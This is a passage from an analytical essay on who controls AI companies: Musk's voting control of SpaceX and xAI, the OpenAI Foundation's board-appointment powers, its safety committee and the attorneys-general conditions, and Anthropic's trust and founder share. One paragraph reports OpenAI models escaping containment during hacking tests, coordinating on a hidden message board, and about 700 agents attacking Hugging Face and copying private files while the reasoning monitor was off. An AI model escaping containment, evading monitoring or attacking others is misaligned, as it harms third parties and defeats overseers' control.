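The separate class vote would let Musk keep much of this power even if he sold most of his stock. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, so he needs only slightly more than that to have a majority of the class. If he kept 480 million Class B shares and sold everything else, he would own 3.6% of SpaceX and have about 22% of the general votes, but he could still elect a majority of the board and prevent his own removal. With ten-vote shares but no class vote, he would need a 9.1% stake to do the same.

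CII objected to this class vote separately from the ten-to-one voting, because the class vote lasts as long as a single Class B share is outstanding. Musk agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the offering, so a sale on this scale could not happen before June 2027. The charter also lets Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members or through certain estate plans, so Musk's heirs could inherit his control.

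### The board that remains

SpaceX is a controlled company, so the Nasdaq exchange exempts it from four of its usual requirements:

- a board with a majority of independent directors
- independent selection of candidates for the board
- a pay committee made up only of independent directors
- yearly reviews of the committees that handle pay and nominations

SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions. It has a single committee for pay and nominations, which includes Antonio Gracias, whom the board does not classify as independent. Gracias runs Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm that leases xAI the computing equipment described above. SpaceX's subsidiaries paid Valor $1.9 billion under those leases in the first four months of 2026.

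The exemptions do not cover the audit committee, which must be independent. It reviews transactions with insiders, except those that company policy approves in advance. The committee had two members at the listing and gained a third days later, when Roelof Botha joined the board (Reuters, *Space Exploration Technologies*, 2026).

When SpaceX listed, five of its eight directors counted as independent under Nasdaq's rules, so it met the first requirement anyway. But those rules define independence mainly by a director's job, payments and family ties. They do not cover whether Musk could remove a director who disagreed with him, and he could remove any director at SpaceX.

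### Limits on shareholders' right to sue

SpaceX's bylaws make it difficult for courts to protect minority shareholders when the board cannot. To bring a derivative suit, which is filed on the company's behalf, a shareholder or group must own at least 3% of the outstanding shares. That is about 395 million shares, which would have cost $53 billion at the offer price. Among the holders named in the prospectus, only Musk and the funds run by Gracias had that many.

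A shareholder who meets the threshold must normally sue in the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes, and gives up the right to a jury. The dispute moves to private arbitration in Houston only if a court makes a final ruling that the Business Court cannot hear it, though press accounts of the listing sometimes made arbitration sound like the first step. Shareholders cannot bring a class action unless the company agrees. These rules cover claims under federal securities law as well as disputes about directors' conduct.

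SpaceX has also opted into a Texas statute that presumes directors and officers acted in good faith. To win, a shareholder must prove both a breach of duty and something worse, such as fraud or intentional misconduct. If Musk chose badly or favoured another of his companies, a shareholder could find it hard to meet either requirement. SpaceX warned investors that a court might refuse to enforce some of the provisions on jury trials, arbitration and where to sue, so their full effect is uncertain.

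SpaceX's charter also gives up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come to its directors, unless a director receives one solely as a SpaceX director. If a chip supplier offered Musk scarce processors without specifying which company they were for, he might be able to send them to another of his companies and owe SpaceX nothing.

Shareholders cannot easily protest by putting proposals to a vote either. A proposer must have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and must solicit holders of 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so even a proposal critical of Musk would require soliciting his support. Yearly proposals at Meta show how many outside investors want equal votes, but SpaceX's outside investors may never get to vote on such a proposal.

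### What the listing added

The listing did make SpaceX much more open. The prospectus is the source for the figures on the Valor leases and on xAI's purchases from Tesla, which totaled $506 million in 2025. SpaceX must now publish accounts every quarter and disclose large changes in ownership. A secret diversion of computing power would be harder to sustain if it was expensive enough to show up in the accounts, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed in the published totals.

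Securities law also punishes false statements and late disclosures, but slowly. In March 2026 a California jury found that two statements Musk made in May 2022 about his purchase of Twitter broke the law. Musk is contesting the result. In May 2026 the SEC filed a proposed judgment against his trust for disclosing its Twitter stake late, according to the agency's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026). SpaceX's bylaws cannot stop the SEC from bringing such cases, but the cases concern what investors were told. A chief executive can misuse a model without telling investors anything false.

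Investors' reactions to Musk's decisions now also affect SpaceX's share price. On August 4, the company reported capital spending of about $18 billion for one quarter, billions more than analysts had expected. The shares fell more than 8% in late trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). They had risen 9.4% to $125.33 during the day, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). By mid-August, they were up 30% for the month.

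Musk has reasons to care about SpaceX's share price, because a low price makes it more expensive to raise money, buy companies and pay staff in stock. But a low price doesn't give anyone the power to cancel a project, and investors who sell simply pass their few votes to the buyer. The listing gave outsiders more information about SpaceX but no additional control over it.

### Long projects and the lack of anyone who can refuse

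The case for Musk's control is that SpaceX attempts things most boards would abandon. It reached orbit six years after its founding and landed a booster seven years after that. Data centres in space may take longer. SpaceX is one of the best examples supporting Goshen and Hamdani's argument for control that investors cannot take back.

SpaceX also attributes some of its speed in AI to how it works. It brought the first cluster of Colossus, its data centre for training AI, online in 122 days, and compares this with an industry norm of about two years. The comparison overstates SpaceX's advantage, because Colossus reused the shell of an existing factory and the norm is for new sites. A chief executive also doesn't need protection from dismissal to build quickly if the board agrees with the plan.

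Musk also has more to lose than most controlling founders. He would bear at least 40% of any loss at SpaceX, and his percentage of the votes is about twice his percentage of the stock, a much smaller gap than Zuckerberg's. Evidence from older dual-class companies suggests this should make him more careful with other shareholders' money.

Financial motives do much less to prevent harm to people who own no shares. Releasing a dangerous model could be profitable, or it could be an honest mistake, and a founder who has been right about rockets may be especially unwilling to listen. At most companies, a worried engineer can go to a director who can overrule the chief executive. At SpaceX, that director can argue with Musk, resign or talk to a regulator, but cannot block him for long.

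### Tesla, where Musk can lose a vote

Musk also runs Tesla, which develops self-driving cars and humanoid robots, but his control there is much less secure. Tesla has a single class of shares, as the Miami Herald noted, so his voting power depends on how much stock he owns. He owned about 20% in November 2025 and slightly less in June 2026.

In January 2024 Musk said he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He wrote on X that he wanted enough to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he said, he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla. This threat gave him some bargaining power beyond his shares, because he already had another AI company that could do the work.

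In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could bring Musk to roughly that level. He would receive up to about 424 million new shares if Tesla meets targets for its operations and market value. More than 75% of the votes cast were in favour. Musk could vote his own shares, so support among other shareholders was lower, but he could not have passed the plan alone. In January 2026, SpaceX's board gave him a billion restricted shares with ten votes each, which he could vote immediately.

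A merger between Tesla and SpaceX may soon end this difference. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, reported in October that both boards had set up special committees to explore one. By late November the companies were close to an all-stock deal, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in Pritchard (2026), *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*. But on December 3 Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that the terms were still unsettled, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

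Any deal needs the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. If all of Musk's roughly 20% can vote, he needs another 30 points from the remaining 80. If other shareholders vote three-quarters of their shares, he needs half of those votes. Musk has said the vote "may or may not succeed" (Phillips, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Is Nearing a Deal for Tesla*).

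Musk's 2025 pay plan gives him a personal interest in the terms of any SpaceX purchase of Tesla. 金融界 explained that if another company buys Tesla, some of the plan's targets count as met, and the purchase price determines how many of the market-value awards he receives. A high price paid in SpaceX stock could therefore bring him more shares in the combined company. If Tesla's other shareholders accept SpaceX shares with one vote each, they will lose their ability to outvote him, and the voting rules in SpaceX's charter will determine who controls Tesla's robots as well as xAI's models.

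## A nonprofit that appoints the board: OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's whole board, although it owns less than a quarter of the stock. Investors and employees own most of the company but appoint none of its directors, and none of them has a position like Musk's at SpaceX. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own colleagues and successors. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they appoint.

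### From capped profits to ordinary stock

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary directly, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above profit, as Not For Private Gain explained in a letter to two attorneys general. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. But Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

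In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity for causes such as health care and education. Former employees, legal experts and other nonprofits objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, arguing that the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty to its beneficiaries by giving up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, also pressed for changes. They supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the plan.

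OpenAI's board changed its plans in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" and become a significant shareholder. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI still had to negotiate new terms with the company. Fortune (2025) reported that those talks took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the deal.

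On October 27, 2025, California's attorney general and OpenAI completed a memorandum of understanding. The next day, Delaware's attorney general announced a statement of no objection. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that Delaware officials approved the charter of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, that same day. The owners' capped claims became ordinary stock, which has no limit on its value. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

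| Holder | Stake on October 28, 2025 | Stake in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23.3% |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish a regular list of its owners, so the 2026 figures are less certain. But they are consistent with OpenAI having issued new shares to others, since the Foundation's stake and Microsoft's both shrank by nearly 14%.

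The Foundation's stock has become more valuable, though its percentage stake is smaller. The stock was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization and $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, when the Foundation also had rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more stock if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, when its job includes telling the company to slow down.

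#### What Microsoft has instead of board seats

Microsoft gained no right to appoint directors, and its influence comes from contracts. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models an independent panel has verified. So the nonprofit lost the special authority over AGI it had under the old structure.

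Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as a cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The October 2025 terms may make it harder for an insider to take command of OpenAI's technology unnoticed, because a chief executive who wanted to keep a powerful model for a private project would have to hide it from Microsoft, which has a contractual right to use it. But the terms don't give Microsoft the right to cancel the project.

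### How a minority owner appoints every director

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which only it holds. According to the memorandum with the California Attorney General, as long as the Foundation keeps this stock, its board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

The Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. If new share issues reduced its stake from 22.5% to 2%, it would still appoint every director. Musk's Class B shares at SpaceX similarly elect a majority of the board however few of them are left. Unlike Musk, the Foundation needs a group of people to agree before it can use its Class N stock.

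OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- merge with another company in a deal that counts as a sale, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares with a vote on directors, or give existing shares such a vote
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's rights

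Moving OpenAI's models to another company would therefore need the Foundation's approval if it amounted to a sale of material assets. So would founder shares like those at Meta. If Altman wanted ten votes per share in elections for directors, the Foundation's board would have to agree in writing. (The rule on new voting shares has an exception for Class B common stock, which the Group can authorise, or issue in acquisitions, without approval.)

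#### When other shareholders can remove a director

The Foundation can remove directors, but shareholders can also dismiss one with two-thirds of the votes, according to Not For Private Gain's description of the Group's charter. Under the same charter, shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Suppose each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation wants to keep a director. The other shareholders own 77.5% of the stock and need 66.7% to dismiss the director, so 86% of their shares would have to vote for dismissal. Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation, because everyone else owns only 54.2%.

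On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would still name the replacements. The shareholders' power is mainly a way to put pressure on individual directors. Investors could use it against a director who kept blocking profitable releases, which is why Not For Private Gain argues that it weakens the Foundation's control.

### Directors who choose their own successors

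The certificate that OpenAI filed in Delaware in December 2015, reproduced in a registration document from OpenAI (2017), set up the nonprofit as a corporation without stock, so there are no shareholders to vote its directors out. The directors fill empty seats themselves, which is common at American charities and works well when the directors care about the charity's purpose. If they stop caring, usually only a court or an attorney general can do much about it.

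In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. Seven of them, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to OpenAI. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

In July, David Vélez of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). If nobody left in the meantime, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the Group's board, or ten if Christiano joined that as well.

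The overlap limits the Foundation's ability to check the Group's board, because most of the people who could overrule a bad order would be the same people who approved it. A majority of eleven takes six votes, so if only Kolter and Christiano are outside the Group's board, the Foundation cannot replace that board at a full meeting unless at least four of the Group's directors agree.

But Altman does not control these directors the way Musk controls SpaceX's. He has one vote on each board. Five of the nine Group directors could dismiss him at a full meeting, but he could replace directors who objected to his orders only if a majority of the Foundation's board sided with him.

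Altman may have influence over who is invited to join the board. Of the eleven directors, only Adam D'Angelo has served without a break since before November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and soon took him back. The others joined or returned afterwards, knowing what had happened to the directors who tried to remove him. That may make them slower to try to remove him again, though it doesn't make them his allies.

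#### Altman's stake

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company's breakdown of its owners at the recapitalization includes no separate stake for him. He might have received shares since then without the public knowing, because a private company doesn't have to publish what its chief executive owns. If OpenAI filed to go public, its prospectus would have to disclose any shares he held.

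Under the present charter, even a large stake would not give Altman a vote on who joins the Group's board, though it would let him vote against removing a friendly director. His formal position is therefore much weaker than Zuckerberg's or Musk's, and he depends on the continued support of his colleagues.

The lack of a stake also removes the financial motive for restraint that defenders of founder control rely on. If OpenAI failed, a chief executive with no stake would lose his job and reputation, but no stock. But he would also have less to gain personally from releasing a risky model early, so his incentives would be closer to what a nonprofit would want.

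### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, subject to conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises the charitable assets that OpenAI holds in the state.

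#### Mission first on safety and security

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but OpenAI Group's charter makes an exception for safety and security. On those issues, its directors must consider only the mission.

Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model is unusually good at helping people attack computer networks, and a three-month delay to fix this would cost $5 billion in sales. An ordinary board could weigh the lost sales against the danger. OpenAI Group's board may ask only whether the delay would help AGI benefit humanity. (A director might still argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue the mission, so money could come back into the discussion indirectly.)

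The exception covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain regretted that it didn't explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how many decisions the exception affects.

#### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the Group agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security.

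As chair, Kolter cannot sit on the Group's board, but he can attend all board and committee meetings as an observer. He must also receive the information that the Group's directors regularly get. This arrangement avoids a weakness of outside overseers, who often learn about a decision only after the company has made it.

The committee can overrule the chief executive's decision to release a model, but it cannot order a release that he opposes.

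Halting releases would be a poor defence if Altman secretly moved an unreleased model to a private project, because there would be no release to stop. The committee could argue that its authority over safety in "model development and deployment" includes private use inside the company, and the wording seems broad enough. But OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that describes the committee's powers more fully, and the members would first have to find out about the project.

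#### Independent directors and advance notice

A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, which excludes employees, managers and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides who meets this test. Only independent directors may sit on its committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations.

The attorneys general also gave OpenAI a year, until October 28, 2026, to have two Foundation directors who don't sit on the Group's board. Сизов mentioned only a Foundation seat for Christiano. If Christiano stayed off the Group's board, his appointment satisfied Delaware's version of the condition. California's version requires a "current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter, which could mean someone who was already a director when the parties signed.

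The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, a material reduction of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a plan at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the attorney general enough time to ask a judge to intervene, but the notice requirement doesn't include the power to veto a plan.

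#### Who can enforce the conditions

| Condition | Who can act if OpenAI breaks it |
|---|---|
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
| The committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the Group; the attorneys general |
| A majority of the Group's directors are independent | The attorneys general, though the Group's board makes the initial judgment |
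| Two Foundation directors stay off the Group's board | The attorneys general |
| The Foundation gives notice of major changes | The attorneys general |

Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises.

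Employees, customers and the public are not parties to the memorandum, so they have no obvious way to enforce it. Large shareholders can sometimes sue to enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, but most have little reason to defend a rule that puts the mission ahead of their profits.

This leaves enforcement mainly to two elected officials, each with many other duties. They do have regular access to the company. Senior staff of the Group must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. Those meetings might reveal a gradual drift from the mission, but they are much less likely to reveal a sudden misuse of a model.

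### The committee at work

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that at other times its requests for more data had delayed a release as a side effect, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted his testimony in a review of OpenAI's first months under the new structure.

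This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's control over safety is more than a formality. The lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may not yet have asked for anything very expensive. Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or what caused them.

A few weeks later the committee faced a harder problem. During internal tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models broke out of the closed computer systems meant to contain them. In July about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran code on its servers and copied private files. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

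There had been warnings. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The software that normally checks the models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about these signs. It said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The right to halt a release is not enough by itself, since the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. If staff can miss what hundreds of agents are doing for weeks, a committee of part-time directors would probably miss a small private project that a chief executive was trying to hide.

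More staff would help the Foundation oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to do this, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own. Taylor testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the corporation on safety.

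OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to research, models and employees without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to have engineers check how the company uses its computing power, though the directors who sit on both boards would have to request the check.

Christiano's arrival may change how the committee works. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who made it. When he joined the committee, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. Someone who says this publicly is unlikely to approve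 releases as a matter of routine, but he is only one of the committee's members.

### The dispute over nominal control

Critics of the recapitalization say the Foundation controls OpenAI only on paper. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever its legal form.

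Not For Private Gain argues in more detail that directors have divided loyalties. As members of the Foundation's board, they owe their loyalty to the mission and the public, but on most business decisions at the Group they must also consider shareholders' profits. Both roles are legal, and OpenAI must train its directors every year on how to separate them. But a director who has helped plan a profitable launch may find it hard to judge that launch impartially, even in good faith.

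The campaign also noticed that the Foundation's rights protect the people who hold them. If most directors cared mainly about commercial success, the appointment right would do little for the mission, but it would shield those directors from Microsoft and other large investors. A structure designed to keep investors from taking control can also keep them from stopping a board that misuses its power. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

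Ties between directors and OpenAI's business make these worries more serious. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have some link to OpenAI's business or its sector. The boards may well still satisfy the formal test of independence, because only Altman is an employee.

OpenAI responds that the boards overlap deliberately, to help the mission and commercial success advance together and to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, while a separate Foundation board might depend on whatever reports the Group chose to send. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the recapitalization, Taylor (2025) also stressed that the nonprofit remained in control and would now have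 the resources to pursue the mission through philanthropy.

The attorneys general rely on the conditions they obtained and their power to enforce them. Jennings told the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain itself called the final terms a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost all control.

Kolter's testimony partly answers Weissman's complaint, since the committee has used its authority to formally delay two models. It doesn't answer the objection about overlapping boards, because Kolter, the committee's chair, is one of the few directors who don't sit on both. If Altman and most of the Group's directors wanted something that the mission forbade, Kolter could warn others, but the Foundation's board could replace those directors only if several of them changed their minds.

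### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He first sued in February 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. By the time the case reached trial, he was also asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor of his own AI company.

The claims that went to the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. According to Fortune (2026), the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely.

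The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that it also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him. Musk said he would appeal, and the judge suggested that this might be difficult.

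Private lawsuits can affect control of OpenAI, since a win for Musk could have changed who runs it. But his case took more than two years to reach a verdict, and OpenAI completed its recapitalization while it was pending. Few other donors could have paid for such a case. Persuading an attorney general to act is still the more realistic route for anyone who thinks the Foundation's directors have abandoned the mission.

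### What a stock market listing would change

Dina reported in July 2026 that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, and Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it could do so sooner. Selling ordinary shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the right to appoint directors belongs to the Class N stock. Investors who wanted a vote on directors would need the Foundation's approval, and California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice if the change took away the Foundation's sole right to appoint them.

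If OpenAI went public, it would probably count as a controlled company, since a single holder would choose all its directors. It could then use the same stock exchange exemptions as SpaceX. But its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees, so the state's attorney general would enforce rules that stock exchanges normally enforce.

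Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive a listing and that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual right of approval. The contract is private, so outsiders cannot check its terms or whether the Foundation and the Group have changed them, but California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of it and any material amendments.

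## A trust that elects most directors and a founders' share: Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has enough votes to fill the other three seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a say in the founders' company but none in the trust, so he cannot remove most of the directors who could dismiss him. In the short run, that leaves him more exposed to dismissal than Musk or Zuckerberg. In the longer run, he may be safer than this suggests, because the founders can apparently overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them.

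### How the trust began

The founders had been developing the trust since they started the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it publicly in 2023. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it serves an aim rather than beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries, such as the grandchildren of the person who set it up, can sue the trustees for misusing the property. The aim of Anthropic's trust matches the one in the company's charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

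Humanity can't sue the trustees, so someone else needs the right to enforce the trust's purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) says the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Morley, Berger and Simmerman are lawyers who had advised Anthropic on the arrangement.

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created for it during a funding round in 2023. The stock has no economic value, and the five trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026). Most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the company board they help to choose, but none of Anthropic's current trustees do.

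The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and was due to cover a majority of the board by 2027. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust had already elected Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

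That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force. His departure left a board of six, three of whom the trust had elected. The charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. So for at least four months the trust had the right to choose most of the board but had not fully used it.

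### Five classes of stock

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Buyers paid $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price ended the day just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

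Those investors bought Class A shares, one of five classes that Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
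| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |

The general vote covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of three directors. It doesn't cover the election of the other four, whom the trust chooses, so the 50.1% can't be added to the trust's seats.

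Class N keeps Amazon and Google out of Anthropic's elections, although their combined 28% of the stock would bring considerable influence over the board at most companies. If Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they turn into Class A and the buyer can vote them. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. (Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, which gives them influence of another kind.)

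Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that will make charitable donations. The fund is separate from the trust, and its shares have no general vote.

The listing shifted control of one seat from investors to founders. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. Now a general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, decides all three seats.

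*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) records that Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2. The company amended it again on November 17, two days before trading began, and left the founders' majority in place.

### How the founders vote their share

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's members as the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decides how to vote the share. With all seven in place, a majority is four, so the Amodei siblings need two of the others. If only three founders remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the vote.

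If no majority of the founders agrees, their Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% in favour. Class A contributes 34.93 percentage points to the "yes" side and Class F adds 35.07. The total is 70%, the same as if the founders' share did not exist. A split among the founders therefore lets the other shareholders decide, which gives all seven a strong reason to settle their differences first.

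The founders' share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Class A holders would then have the whole general vote, but they could fill only about a third of the seats each year. The trust would still elect most of the directors through Class T, which has no end date.

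#### Why new shares cannot dilute it

Anthropic's charter sets the votes on the founders' Class F share at 50.1% of the total, however many Class A shares the company issues. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes between them, the Class F share has 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the Class F share has 20.08 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay for acquisitions in stock without reducing the Class F share's percentage of the vote, whereas new stock at Meta can dilute Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares.

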